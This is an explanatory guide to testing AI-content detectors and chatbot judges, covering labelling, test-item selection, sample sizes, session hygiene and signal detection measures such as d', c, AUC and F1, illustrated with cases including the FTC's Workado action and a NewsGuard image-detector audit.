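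Full Fact's *Row over ‘Jimmy Savile’ banner images in Makerfield by-election* shows how fact-checkers can combine several kinds of evidence. Two versions of a picture of Reform UK councillors were circulating, and some people claimed that the edited one was the original. Full Fact asked a forensics expert to examine both. It also noted that one of the councillors had apologised for appearing beside the banner, which is strong evidence that the other version was genuine and doesn't depend on analysing the image.

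A tester shouldn't use another AI detector's verdict as the main evidence of origin. If the two detectors make the same mistake, the test will record it as a correct answer.

Two people should label every item independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the tester should report how often they agreed before discussing the items. Raw agreement can overstate their reliability when most items are of one kind. A common correction for chance agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two labellers agree on 180 of 200 items, or 90 per cent. If each calls half the items synthetic, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, and kappa is 0.8. If each calls only 10 per cent synthetic, chance agreement is 82 per cent and kappa falls to about 0.44. Raw agreement is the same in both cases, but in the second the labellers agree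 much less often on which items are synthetic.

Some disagreements will disappear when the labellers look at the evidence together. Items that remain doubtful should go into an "unresolved" class, which the tester leaves out of the main score. On the evidence available, the politicians' five photographs belong there if the question is whether AI played any part. The tester has to decide which items are unresolved before seeing the judge's verdicts, because otherwise the tester could easily move embarrassing errors out of the score.

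The tester should still report how many items are unresolved and how the judge classified them, because they may be the hardest ones. Suppose a judge flags 5 of 100 genuine items and all 5 unresolved items. Its reported false alarm rate is 5 per cent, but if the unresolved items were all genuine, the rate would be 10 out of 105, or about 9.5 per cent.

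## Choosing the test items and running the test

Correct labels are of little use if the test items don't resemble the ones people will give the judge. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, took action against Workado over this problem. Workado sold an "AI Content Detector" to marketers, students and other writers, and advertised it as 98.3 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company hadn't tested the underlying model on its customers' kind of writing. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online, and the accuracy figure came from tests on abstracts of research papers. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5 per cent.

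The case also produced a lower figure. The FTC's April 2025 announcement gave the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53 per cent, but in the complaint, 53.2 per cent is the detection rate, the share of AI-written, non-academic texts that the model caught. If half the texts in that test were human-written and both figures came from the same run, the false alarm rate was only about 4 per cent.

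In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the two students, Sivesind and Winje, published results for academic abstracts that imply a detection rate of 99.7 per cent and a false alarm rate of about 3 per cent. The change of material therefore seems to have made the detector miss far more AI text without raising its false alarm rate much.

Workado settled. The FTC's final order forbids the company to advertise a detector's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time.

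### Difficult genuine items

A tester can make almost any judge's false alarm rate look low by choosing easy genuine items. A better test set starts from what users submit and includes difficult cases in realistic numbers.

| Use | Genuine items to include | Why a judge might reject them |
|---|---|---|
| Checking viral photos | Crops, screenshots and copies sent through messaging apps | Compression and resizing alter fine detail |
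| Checking footage of emergencies | Blurred clips, night scenes, smoke, coloured light | The scene looks unnatural |
| Checking student work | Short answers, formulaic prose, essays by second-language writers | The wording is predictable |
| Checking news claims | True reports of surprising events after the model's training data ends | The model has no record of the event |

The last row matters most for chatbots. A chatbot that can't search the web has to judge a recent event by whether it sounds plausible, and some true events sound implausible. To find out whether the chatbot rejects these events because they are recent or because they are surprising, the tester should also include unsurprising recent events and surprising events from before the cut-off. If the chatbot can search, the tester should record whether it did.

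It also helps to test the same item in several conditions. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) describes how two Reuters journalists did this with 40 fakes made with Meta's image generator, Muse Image. They tested a tool Meta had previewed, which looks for an invisible watermark in Muse pictures. The tool verified all 40 originals. After the journalists cropped the pictures to between about a third and a half of their original size, it failed to verify 22 of them (55 per cent).

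Meta said on its website that the tool could identify its images even when cropped, but told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might destroy the signal. Because the test used only 40 pictures, the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be from about 40 to 70 per cent, but the drop from a perfect score is too large to be chance. The test included no genuine photographs. A fuller version would include some, cropped in the same way.

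Fakes need to be realistic too, and they should include some that have been disguised. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI model rewrite abstracts published in 2013–15 or write new ones from the articles. The detector Pangram missed 19.4 per cent of these abstracts. They then ran the same texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text to evade detectors, and Pangram missed 98.5 per cent. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense, so some may have been useless as fakes.

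### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence about false alarms on a particular group of writers is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average they wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1 per cent of the Americans'. All seven detectors flagged the same fifth or so of the Chinese students' essays.

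The likely explanation was predictability, since writers with smaller vocabularies tend to choose more common words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a follow-up in which the researchers changed only the vocabulary. False alarms fell when ChatGPT made the word choices in the Chinese students' essays sound more native, and rose when it simplified the word choices in the American essays. ChatGPT had edited both sets, so the detectors seem to have been reacting to the vocabulary rather than the AI's involvement.

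Those detectors are old, and newer tests have had more varied results. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias against non-native speakers of Czech in three kinds of detector. Non-native Czech was less predictable than native Czech, apparently because learners make grammatical errors, to which language models assign low probability. By the same measure, Liang's English essays by non-native writers were still more predictable than the native ones, so the Czech result doesn't refute the English one.

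Genre mattered far more than the writer's first language. The simplest of the Czech detectors, trained mainly on newspapers and magazines, flagged 8.7 per cent of non-native essays and 6.2 per cent of native ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also flagged 80.2 per cent of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A tester who used only essays would have thought the detector fairly safe.

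Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on documents that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company. Four detectors flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the documents from 2018–22 as AI-written, and six flagged more than 88 per cent. Some of that spread comes from the method, because they converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied the same threshold of 0.5. The highest rates may reflect a badly placed threshold more than a poor ability to tell human from AI writing. The test also included no AI-written texts, so a detector that called everything human would have tied for the best score.

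Having a native speaker edit the documents also changed the detectors' false alarm rates. MAGE's rate fell from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent, while Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent. A test for use in universities should therefore include both edited and unedited work.

Neither retest settles how today's commercial detectors treat second-language English. Turnitin, which sells one, found a significant difference only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Although this is the company's own analysis, it is a good reason to report short texts separately. The same paper mentions anecdotal reports that people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI, so autistic writers are another group worth including. To find out whether a group fares worse, a tester needs texts by other people on the same task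 and of similar length.

### Old texts and new ones

Researchers often use writing from before ChatGPT because they can be fairly sure a person wrote it. Karr and colleagues found that the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 original abstracts from 2013–15. Of 336 abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 14.9 per cent and GPTZero 8.9 per cent.

The second pair of figures can't be read as false alarm rates because some of the recent authors may have used AI, so Karr and colleagues call them "flag rates". Pangram's ranged from 2.1 per cent in chemistry to 26.6 per cent in theology. Theologians may use AI more, write more like AI, or both.

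Old texts have drawbacks too. Writing styles change, and a detector's developers may have trained it on the same articles used in the test. The best genuine items are recent texts whose origin the tester can establish, such as essays written under supervision. These are expensive to collect, so a sensible compromise is a large set of old texts and a smaller set of new, supervised ones. If the judge rejects a much higher proportion of the new texts, the results on the old ones overstated how well it recognises genuine writing.

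### Matching fakes with genuine items

Even with good items of both kinds, a judge may be able to tell them apart by something irrelevant. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* that in the collections used to train image detectors, the real images are mostly JPEG files and the generated ones mostly PNG files. JPEG compression leaves faint traces in an image and PNG compression doesn't, so a detector can learn to answer "fake" whenever the traces are missing. It will then do well on any test with the same imbalance, but it may reject a genuine screenshot saved as a PNG and accept a fake saved as a JPEG.

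To measure how far detectors rely on this shortcut, Xu and colleagues took 150 real and 150 generated images from each of 24 collections. They prepared four versions of every image: the untouched file, a JPEG, a WebP (another compressed format) and a copy degraded as if people had reposted it three times on social media. They tested each detector on all 16 combinations of real and generated versions, such as real JPEGs against generated WebPs. If a detector ignores the format, swapping the two groups' formats should leave its AUC about the same.

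| Detector | Average AUC | AUC in its worst combination | Average change in AUC after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| GAPL | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| OmniAID | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| CuRe | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| SaySee | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Swapping the image formats changed the AUC by an average of 0.06 to 0.36 for eight of the ten trained detectors. NPR's worst AUC is far below 0.5, the score expected from guessing, so the format was biasing the detector toward the wrong answer. GAPL averages 0.98 on seven standard benchmarks. Its decline here is partly due to harder images, but they don't explain the effect of the swap, which changes only the formats.

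Xu and colleagues developed SaySee, a detector that compares an image with written descriptions of real and AI-generated pictures, then uses real images in many formats to correct for the effect of the format. They also ran the comparison of detectors themselves, so an independent replication would be useful, but the evidence that other detectors use the shortcut doesn't depend on SaySee being the best.

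Subject matter can mislead a detector in the same way. An early, uncorrected version of SaySee rated real paintings, illustrations, 3D renders, screenshots and document pages as more AI-generated than real photographs. If the genuine items in a test are all photographs and half the fakes are illustrations, a judge could score well just by recognising illustrations.

The remedy is to pair each fake with a genuine item that has the same subject, type of source and file format. For example, a phone photo of a flooded street needs a generated picture of a flooded street that looks like a phone photo and has the same dimensions. Both should then go through the same steps, such as the same crop and messaging app. Saving everything as a JPEG at the end is a weaker fix, because the real photo may already have been a JPEG and would then be compressed twice, and the fake only once. Starting from an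 uncompressed camera file avoids this.

Text is easier to pair. Estevanell-Valladares, Picazo-Izquierdo and Mitkov, in *Detection of AI-generated Content in Scientific Abstracts*, took abstracts of papers published before 2021 and had GPT-4.1 generate a counterpart for each. The tester should check that the two versions are about the same length. For factual claims, the tester can pair a true report with a false one about the same kind of event, from the same kind of outlet.

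The tester can check for leftover shortcuts by writing a simple program that uses only incidental properties, such as file type, file size, dimensions or word count. If the program can separate the fakes from the genuine items better than chance, the judge might be able to do so the same way. The tester should normally remove metadata when testing a forensic detector, but should keep it when testing a tool that reads signed records, because those records are the tool's evidence.

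### How many genuine items a claim needs

The early inoculation studies used two or three true items. Tests of machines can be larger, but people still tend to read too much into a result with no false alarms. If a judge's actual false alarm rate is F, the chance that it accepts all of *n* unrelated genuine items is (1 − F)ⁿ. A judge that wrongly rejects 20 per cent of genuine items would still accept 15 out of 15 about 3.5 per cent of the time, so that result doesn't rule out a false alarm rate of 20 per cent.

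The convention is usually to report the error rate at which a clean result would occur 5 per cent of the time. For *n* items, this is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, or 20 per cent for 15 items. The exact figures are slightly lower.

| Genuine items, with no false alarms | Upper limit on the false alarm rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

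*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, mentions a study in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments. That is a good result, but it's consistent with a detector that wrongly flags nearly one honest student in 50. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, found no false alarms and reported a "zero false positive rate", but the data only support a rate below about 1.5 per cent.

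Karr and colleagues used 306 old abstracts, which is just enough to establish that the rate is below 1 per cent for abstracts of that kind, but not for each subject separately. Only 74 were in theology, where the upper limit is about 4 per cent.

Each false alarm raises the number of genuine items a tester needs to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent. One false alarm raises it to 473, and two raise it to 628. Even a good judge with a true rate of 0.5 per cent has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 genuine items without a false alarm, so a tester who hopes to support a claim of "below 1 per cent" should collect well over 300. The extra items don't each need a matching fake, as long as they have the same mix of subjects and formats as the rest.

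These calculations assume that the items are unrelated. Three hundred frames from ten videos should be counted as much closer to ten items than to 300, because whatever makes the judge reject one frame will probably make it reject others from the same video. The same goes for 300 essays by 20 students.

The tester also has to decide what counts as one case. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university applications from before ChatGPT. Both rarely flagged an individual essay as AI, but applicants submit several essays, so the chance of at least one false alarm per applicant was higher. If each essay had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, an applicant with four essays would have about a 4 per cent chance of at least one. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI also raised the false alarm rate, much more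 for Pangram than for GPTZero. A tester should decide how to count such verdicts before seeing any.

### Running the test

Each item should go into a fresh session, because an AI judge can repeat its answer about one item when asked about the next. Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, found this fault in Gemini in July 2026. In *Warning*, Schenk describes making one picture and one video with Google's AI and taking a real photo and a real video himself. He uploaded them to Gemini in four separate chats, two with the real item first and two with the AI item first, and asked whether each file had a SynthID watermark. In all four chats Gemini gave the same answer for the second file as for the first, even though a graphic appeared each time to show that it was contacting the detection tool. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files, and it persisted when the first file was a picture and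 the second a video.

Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this. While the fault lasted, it could have ruined a much larger test. If a tester had uploaded 100 fakes and 100 genuine items to one chat, starting with a fake that Gemini detected, Gemini would have answered "fake" 200 times and looked like Judge A. If the first item had been genuine, Gemini would have looked far too ready to accept items as genuine. The watermark reader might have been working perfectly in both cases.

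Schenk could see the fault because he tried both orders. Even with fresh sessions, the tester should randomize the item order and turn off any memory feature that carries information between chats.

The Intercept's experience shows why the tester needs to save everything. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. In *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), The Intercept reports that its journalists asked Gemini to check the picture for a SynthID watermark. Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified it, and they published a story that relied on this answer. When they asked again, Gemini called the picture "an authentic photograph" and did not mention SynthID. The third time, it said that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the image.

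The picture was certainly altered, since an undoctored version existed and the White House didn't dispute that. But nobody outside Google could tell whether the first answer had reported a watermark that wasn't there or the third had missed a real one. Google's staff couldn't reproduce the first result and asked for the exact wording of the prompt, which the journalists hadn't kept. The first test had also involved three files in one chat. Gemini's second answer described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fitted the undoctored photo, so Gemini may have confused the two pictures.

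For every verdict, the tester should keep the exact file, the full prompt and reply, the date, the model version and settings, and whether the judge used a tool such as a watermark reader or web search. File names should be neutral, because a name like "AI robot 7" gives the answer away, and Gemini's first reply to The Intercept referred to the uploaded files by name. The wording of the question and any examples in the prompt should stay the same throughout, because changing either can change the verdicts.

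Some products don't display a model version, and companies can change the model without notice. A tester can check for this by running the same 20 or 30 items at the beginning and end of the test. If many of the verdicts change, the earlier and later parts of the test may have measured different systems.

Repeated runs show how consistent a judge is. Two chatbots might each reject 10 per cent of genuine photos, one because it always rejects the same 10 photos in 100 and the other because it has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting any photo each time. A single run can't distinguish them. If someone asks the second chatbot about a genuine photo five times, there is a 41 per cent chance that it will answer "fake" at least once. Taking the majority verdict of the five would cut its false alarm rate to about 1 per cent, but would leave the first chatbot's rate at 10 per cent.

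Five runs of each item are enough to reveal large inconsistencies. The main score should match how people will use the judge, so if they will ask it once per item, the tester should average the rates from the individual runs rather than take a majority vote. Running 60 genuine photos five times gives a better estimate of how the judge treats those photos, but for estimating how it treats other genuine photos, the sample size is still 60, not 300.

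## Calculating discernment and response bias

To calculate discernment (d') and response bias (c), a tester needs only the detection rate, H, and the false alarm rate, F.

### The formulas

Both formulas use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1). z(p) is the point with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84 per cent lies to the left of 1, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel, the function is NORMSINV.

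Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Their worked example also applies to fakes. If a judge flags 93.32 per cent of the fakes and 30.85 per cent of the genuine items, z(0.9332) is 1.5 and z(0.3085) is −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5.

On the two bell curves of evidence, this judge's threshold is 0.5 standard deviations above the average genuine item and 1.5 below the average fake. The two averages are therefore 2 standard deviations apart, and that distance is d'. Moving the threshold toward one average would move it the same distance away from the other, so d' would still be 2.

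The other measure, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the threshold. Here the midpoint is 1 standard deviation above the average genuine item, and the threshold is 0.5 standard deviations below it, so the judge leans toward answering "fake".

A d' of 0 means the judge rejects fakes and genuine items at the same rate. A judge that catches 99 per cent of fakes and rejects 1 per cent of genuine items has a d' of 4.65. When c is 0, the judge misses fakes at the same rate as it rejects genuine items.

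### Which way c points

Batailler and colleagues, like many who study news, treat truth as the signal. Their H is therefore 1 − F in the notation used here, and their F is 1 − H. This swap leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c in their study means a leaning toward "fake", as a negative c does here.

Studies of AI images more often use the convention adopted here. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) treats "AI-generated" as the signal. After training, the analysts' d' rose by 0.36 and c changed by −0.12, a small and statistically insignificant shift toward answering "AI". In a study with truth as the signal, the same −0.12 would have meant people had become more trusting.

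Another source of confusion, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, is that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c. If a paper reports the two rates, recalculating c from them is safest.

### Rates of 0 and 1

The formulas don't work when a judge catches every fake or accepts every genuine item, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of items flagged and 1 to the total. Fifteen out of 15 becomes 15.5 ÷ 16, or 0.969, and none out of 15 becomes 0.5 ÷ 16, or 0.031. The tester should correct every rate this way, including those that don't need it, so that all judges are treated the same.

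*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared this correction with an older one that changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1. Hautus simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of ability, threshold and test size. Adding 0.5 usually gave the less biased estimate of d'. It always underestimated d' on average, while the older rule could overestimate or underestimate it. The bias was worst at extreme thresholds. When the true d' was 1, the false alarm rate was 95 per cent and there were 100 trials, the older rule gave an average d' of only 0.56.

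The correction also limits how high d' can be. A judge that makes no mistakes on 15 fakes and 15 genuine items gets 3.7, and one that makes no mistakes on 100 of each gets 5.2. Perfect scores from tests of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

Of the three judges from the first section, Judge C caught 85 of 100 fakes and rejected 5 of 100 genuine items, which gives a corrected d' of 2.62 and a c of 0.29. Judge B caught 95 fakes and rejected 60 genuine items, which gives a d' of 1.35 and a c of −0.93. Judge A flagged everything, so its d' is 0 and its c is −2.58, the lowest possible with 100 items of each kind.

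### NewsGuard's audit of five image detectors

In May 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit with enough detail to calculate both measures. For the audit, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) collected 15 genuine images related to the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth. They used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make two new versions of each image. One was lightly edited, with better lighting and a blurred background. The other was heavily altered to change its meaning, for example by showing a missile hitting a ship or a different country's flag.

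Five detectors, each in its free or cheapest version, scored all 45 images, and a score of 50 per cent or more counted as a verdict of "AI-generated". The d' and c values in the table are calculated from the genuine and heavily altered images only.

| Tool | Genuine flagged (of 15) | Heavily altered flagged (of 15) | Lightly edited flagged (of 15) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 1 | 15 | 13 | 3.2 | −0.3 |
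| ZeroGPT | 3 | 14 | 12 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| Hive, if it caught 11 | 0 | 11 | 4 | 2.4 | +0.6 |
| Hive, if it caught 9 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 2.1 | +0.8 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | +1.1 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 12 | 14 | 1.0 | −0.3 |

Hive has two rows because NewsGuard's article gives two inconsistent figures for Hive's result on the heavily altered images. The figures are nine of 15, which is 60 per cent, and 73.33 per cent, which would be 11 of 15.

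For ScamAI, the corrected detection rate is 12.5 ÷ 16, or 0.781, and the corrected false alarm rate is 6.5 ÷ 16, or 0.406. The z values are 0.776 and −0.237, which give a d' of 1.01 and a c of −0.27.

ScamAI caught 80 per cent of the altered images and Sightengine caught 33 per cent, but Sightengine has the higher d' because it rejected none of the genuine images, while ScamAI rejected six. If both tools fit the bell-curve model, lowering Sightengine's threshold until it rejected as many genuine images as ScamAI would let it catch about 89 per cent of the altered ones.

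The article's headline is about authentic images. Ranking the detectors by false alarms alone would put Hive and Sightengine in a tie for first, although they missed more altered images than the others. AI or Not made one false alarm and caught every altered image, so its d' is much higher than any other detector's.

AI or Not, ZeroGPT and ScamAI have almost the same c, −0.27, which is a slight bias toward "fake". The large differences in their results therefore come mostly from how well they separate real images from fake ones.

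### The lightly edited images

The calculations so far exclude the lightly edited images. These count as genuine if the question is whether the meaning changed, and as altered if the question is whether AI was used at all.

| Tool | d' without the light edits | d' if light edits are genuine | d' if light edits are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ZeroGPT | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
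| Hive, if it caught 11 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Hive, if it caught 9 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Sightengine | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| ScamAI | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Every tool does worst when lightly edited images count as genuine. ScamAI flagged more of the lightly edited images than of the heavily altered ones, and Sightengine flagged four lightly edited images and five heavily altered ones. Neither tool's verdict helps much in judging whether an edit changed what a picture shows.

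ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that his company's model classes any genuine image with an AI filter as AI-manipulated. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said his company's basic model is meant to flag images that are fully AI-generated or heavily edited. By ScamAI's own definition, its model classified 14 of the 15 lightly edited images correctly, but the six unedited images it flagged were still errors.

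### How little 15 items can settle

Sightengine's lead over ScamAI depends on a single image. If Sightengine had wrongly flagged one of the 15 genuine images, its d' would have dropped from 1.5 to 0.9, slightly below ScamAI's.

A tester can estimate the uncertainty with a standard error:

SE(d') = √[ H(1 − H) ÷ (n₁ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (n₂ φ(z(F))²) ]

Here n₁ is the number of fakes, n₂ is the number of genuine items, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, which is e^(−x²/2) ÷ √(2π). The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of d'. The standard error of c is half that of d'.

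The formula is only a rough guide with so few images, but the intervals are so wide that a better method would still leave them wide. ScamAI's d' could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.0, Sightengine's from about 0 to 2.9, and AI or Not's from 1.7 to 4.7. AI or Not probably discerns better than ScamAI, since it got 29 of these 30 images right and ScamAI got 21.

In the audit, the interval for response bias (c) is about −0.7 to 0.2 for ScamAI and 0.4 to 1.8 for Sightengine. These intervals don't overlap, so we can be fairly confident that ScamAI answers "fake" more readily than Sightengine on images like these. We can't tell from the audit which discerns better.

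A tool with a clean record on 15 images may still reject genuine material. During the same war, people shared a Hive result that gave a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a 96.9 per cent probability of being AI-generated.

For a judge with a d' of 2 and no response bias, the margin of error on d' is about 1.1 with 15 items of each kind, 0.4 with 100 and 0.3 with 200. Comparing two judges takes more items than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain.

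The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but NewsGuard's altered images were versions of its genuine ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, which used 198 portraits, made up of 66 real faces and two AI versions of each. To account for this, they repeated the following procedure 10,000 times: draw 66 faces at random, with repeats allowed, include all three versions of each, and recalculate the scores. The middle 95 per cent of the results forms the confidence interval. For one model with a d' of 2.42, the interval ran from 2.0 to 3.2, so the estimate is imprecise even with 198 portraits.

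### Judges that give scores

NewsGuard converted each tool's percentage into a yes or no using a threshold of 50 per cent. A tester who keeps the percentages can calculate the results at any other threshold.

Suppose a detector scores four fakes at 90, 80, 60 and 30, and four genuine items at 70, 40, 20 and 10. The tester uses each score in turn as the threshold and calculates both rates.

| Answer "fake" at or above | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
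|---|---|---|
| 90 | 25% | 0% |
| 80 | 50% | 0% |
| 70 | 50% | 25% |
| 60 | 75% | 25% |
| 40 | 75% | 50% |
| 30 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots these pairs, with the false alarm rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The curve for a detector that guesses follows the diagonal on average, while the curve for a good detector rises steeply toward the top left corner.

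The AUC is the area under this curve, and it equals the share of fake–genuine pairs in which the fake gets the higher score. In the example, the fake has the higher score in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 13 ÷ 16, or 0.81.

If the two kinds of item follow bell curves of equal width, the measures convert into each other:

AUC = Φ(d' ÷ √2)

d' = √2 × z(AUC)

Φ is the inverse of z, so Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. A d' of 2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92.

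Scores can show whether a judge can tell human texts from AI texts, even if it always gives the same answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six families of language models whether German texts were by a human or an AI. He scored each text by how much more probable the word for "AI" was than the word for "human", and calculated d' from the AUC of those scores rather than relying on the models' one-word answers. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts, so the answers alone would have been nearly useless.

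Some d' values were negative, meaning that the judge tended to give human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts. One version of the model Qwen3, for example, had a d' of −1.01 on newspaper articles. A bias toward one answer can't cause this, because it shifts all the scores together. A slightly negative d' may be due to chance, but a strongly negative one suggests that the judge treats signs of human writing as signs of AI.

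A chatbot that answers only "fake" or "genuine" provides a single point on the curve. Drawing straight lines from that point to the two corners still gives an area, but this area is ½(1 + H − F), the average of the detection rate and the share of genuine items accepted. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) add a note to their results in *REALIS* because one of their image detectors gave only yes-or-no decisions.

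An AUC calculated from a single point puts chatbots at a disadvantage. Judge C would get 0.90, whereas a detector with the same d' that gave scores would get about 0.97. A tester who compares a chatbot with a detector that gives scores should use d' for both, or ask the chatbot for a confidence rating with each verdict.

### Why the gap between average scores is misleading

A simpler method is to compare the average score for fakes with the average score for genuine items. Many studies of misinformation compare people's ratings of true and false news in the same way.

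In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) calculated the gap between average ratings of true and false news for hypothetical readers who all have a d' of exactly 1 and differ only in how they use a 1-to-7 scale. Readers who use the whole scale fairly evenly give true news an average of 4.499 and false news 3.501 (a gap of 0.997, calculated from unrounded averages). The gap is 1.184 for more sceptical readers, who mostly give low ratings, and 2.180 for readers who are no more sceptical than the first group but mostly choose 1 or 7.

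By this measure, the third group looks more than twice as discerning as the first, though all three are equally good at telling true from false. Their AUCs differed by only 0.019.

Higham and colleagues found the same problem in data from a 2022 experiment with about 1,200 players of the Bad News game. Average ratings fell more for false news than for true news after the game, and the original researchers took this as better discernment. But the AUC barely changed, from 0.82 before the game to 0.83 after it, while the players' bias toward "false" rose from 0.11 to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

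AI detectors are at least as vulnerable, because developers can stretch or compress the scores as they like. Two detectors that rank every item in the same order are equally good at telling fakes from genuine items, but one might give fakes an average score of 55 and genuine items 45, while the other gives them 95 and 5.

### Accuracy, F1 and other measures

Published tests of detectors usually report other measures. The NewsGuard results show how much scores on these measures can differ for the same verdicts. The last row shows the results for a judge that always answers "fake".

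| Tool | Altered images caught | Balanced accuracy | F1 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 100% | 97% | 0.97 | 3.2 |
| ZeroGPT | 93% | 87% | 0.88 | 2.1 |
| Hive, if it caught 11 | 73% | 87% | 0.85 | 2.4 |
| Hive, if it caught 9 | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| ScamAI | 80% | 70% | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Sightengine | 33% | 67% | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| "Fake" every time | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0 |

Plain accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the mix of fake and genuine items, and researchers sometimes choose the threshold after looking at the correct answers. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) used whichever threshold best separated the real and generated test images. The resulting accuracy is a best case, since a detector's users don't have the correct answers in advance. The paper sensibly doesn't treat accuracy as a main measure.

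A detector can also have low accuracy because its threshold is badly placed, which is much easier to fix than poor evidence. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) found that image detectors often miss fakes because the threshold they learned in training no longer suits newer images. Adjusting only the threshold improved accuracy substantially.

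Balanced accuracy averages the detection rate and the share of genuine items accepted, so it doesn't depend on the ratio of fake to genuine items. But it still combines discernment with response bias. ScamAI is slightly ahead of Sightengine on balanced accuracy, although it is behind on d', because Sightengine's high threshold makes it miss many of the altered images.

F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct. The formula is 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). It leaves out correctly accepted genuine items, so it favors judges that readily call items fake. On NewsGuard's images, a judge that flagged everything as fake would get 0.67 and score higher than Sightengine. On a test with 350 fakes and 50 genuine items, the same judge would get 0.93.

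A detector can rank highly on F1 even when it flags most real images as AI-generated. Gushchin and colleagues tested detectors on a set of especially difficult images, giving real and AI-generated images equal weight in F1. EFFORT came second, with an F1 of 0.68, even though it flagged 59 per cent of the real images. Flagging every image would have scored 0.67.

AUC has the opposite weakness, because it does not reflect the threshold the detector uses. On the same images, the detector LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12 per cent of the fakes at its standard threshold, because nearly all its scores, for both real and generated images, were below it. LASTED may be useful to someone who can lower the threshold, but someone who sees only its verdicts will miss most of the fakes.

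AUC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would choose, such as one at which a detector wrongly flags half of the human essays. A more useful measure for a university is the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, such as the share of AI essays caught when the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones.

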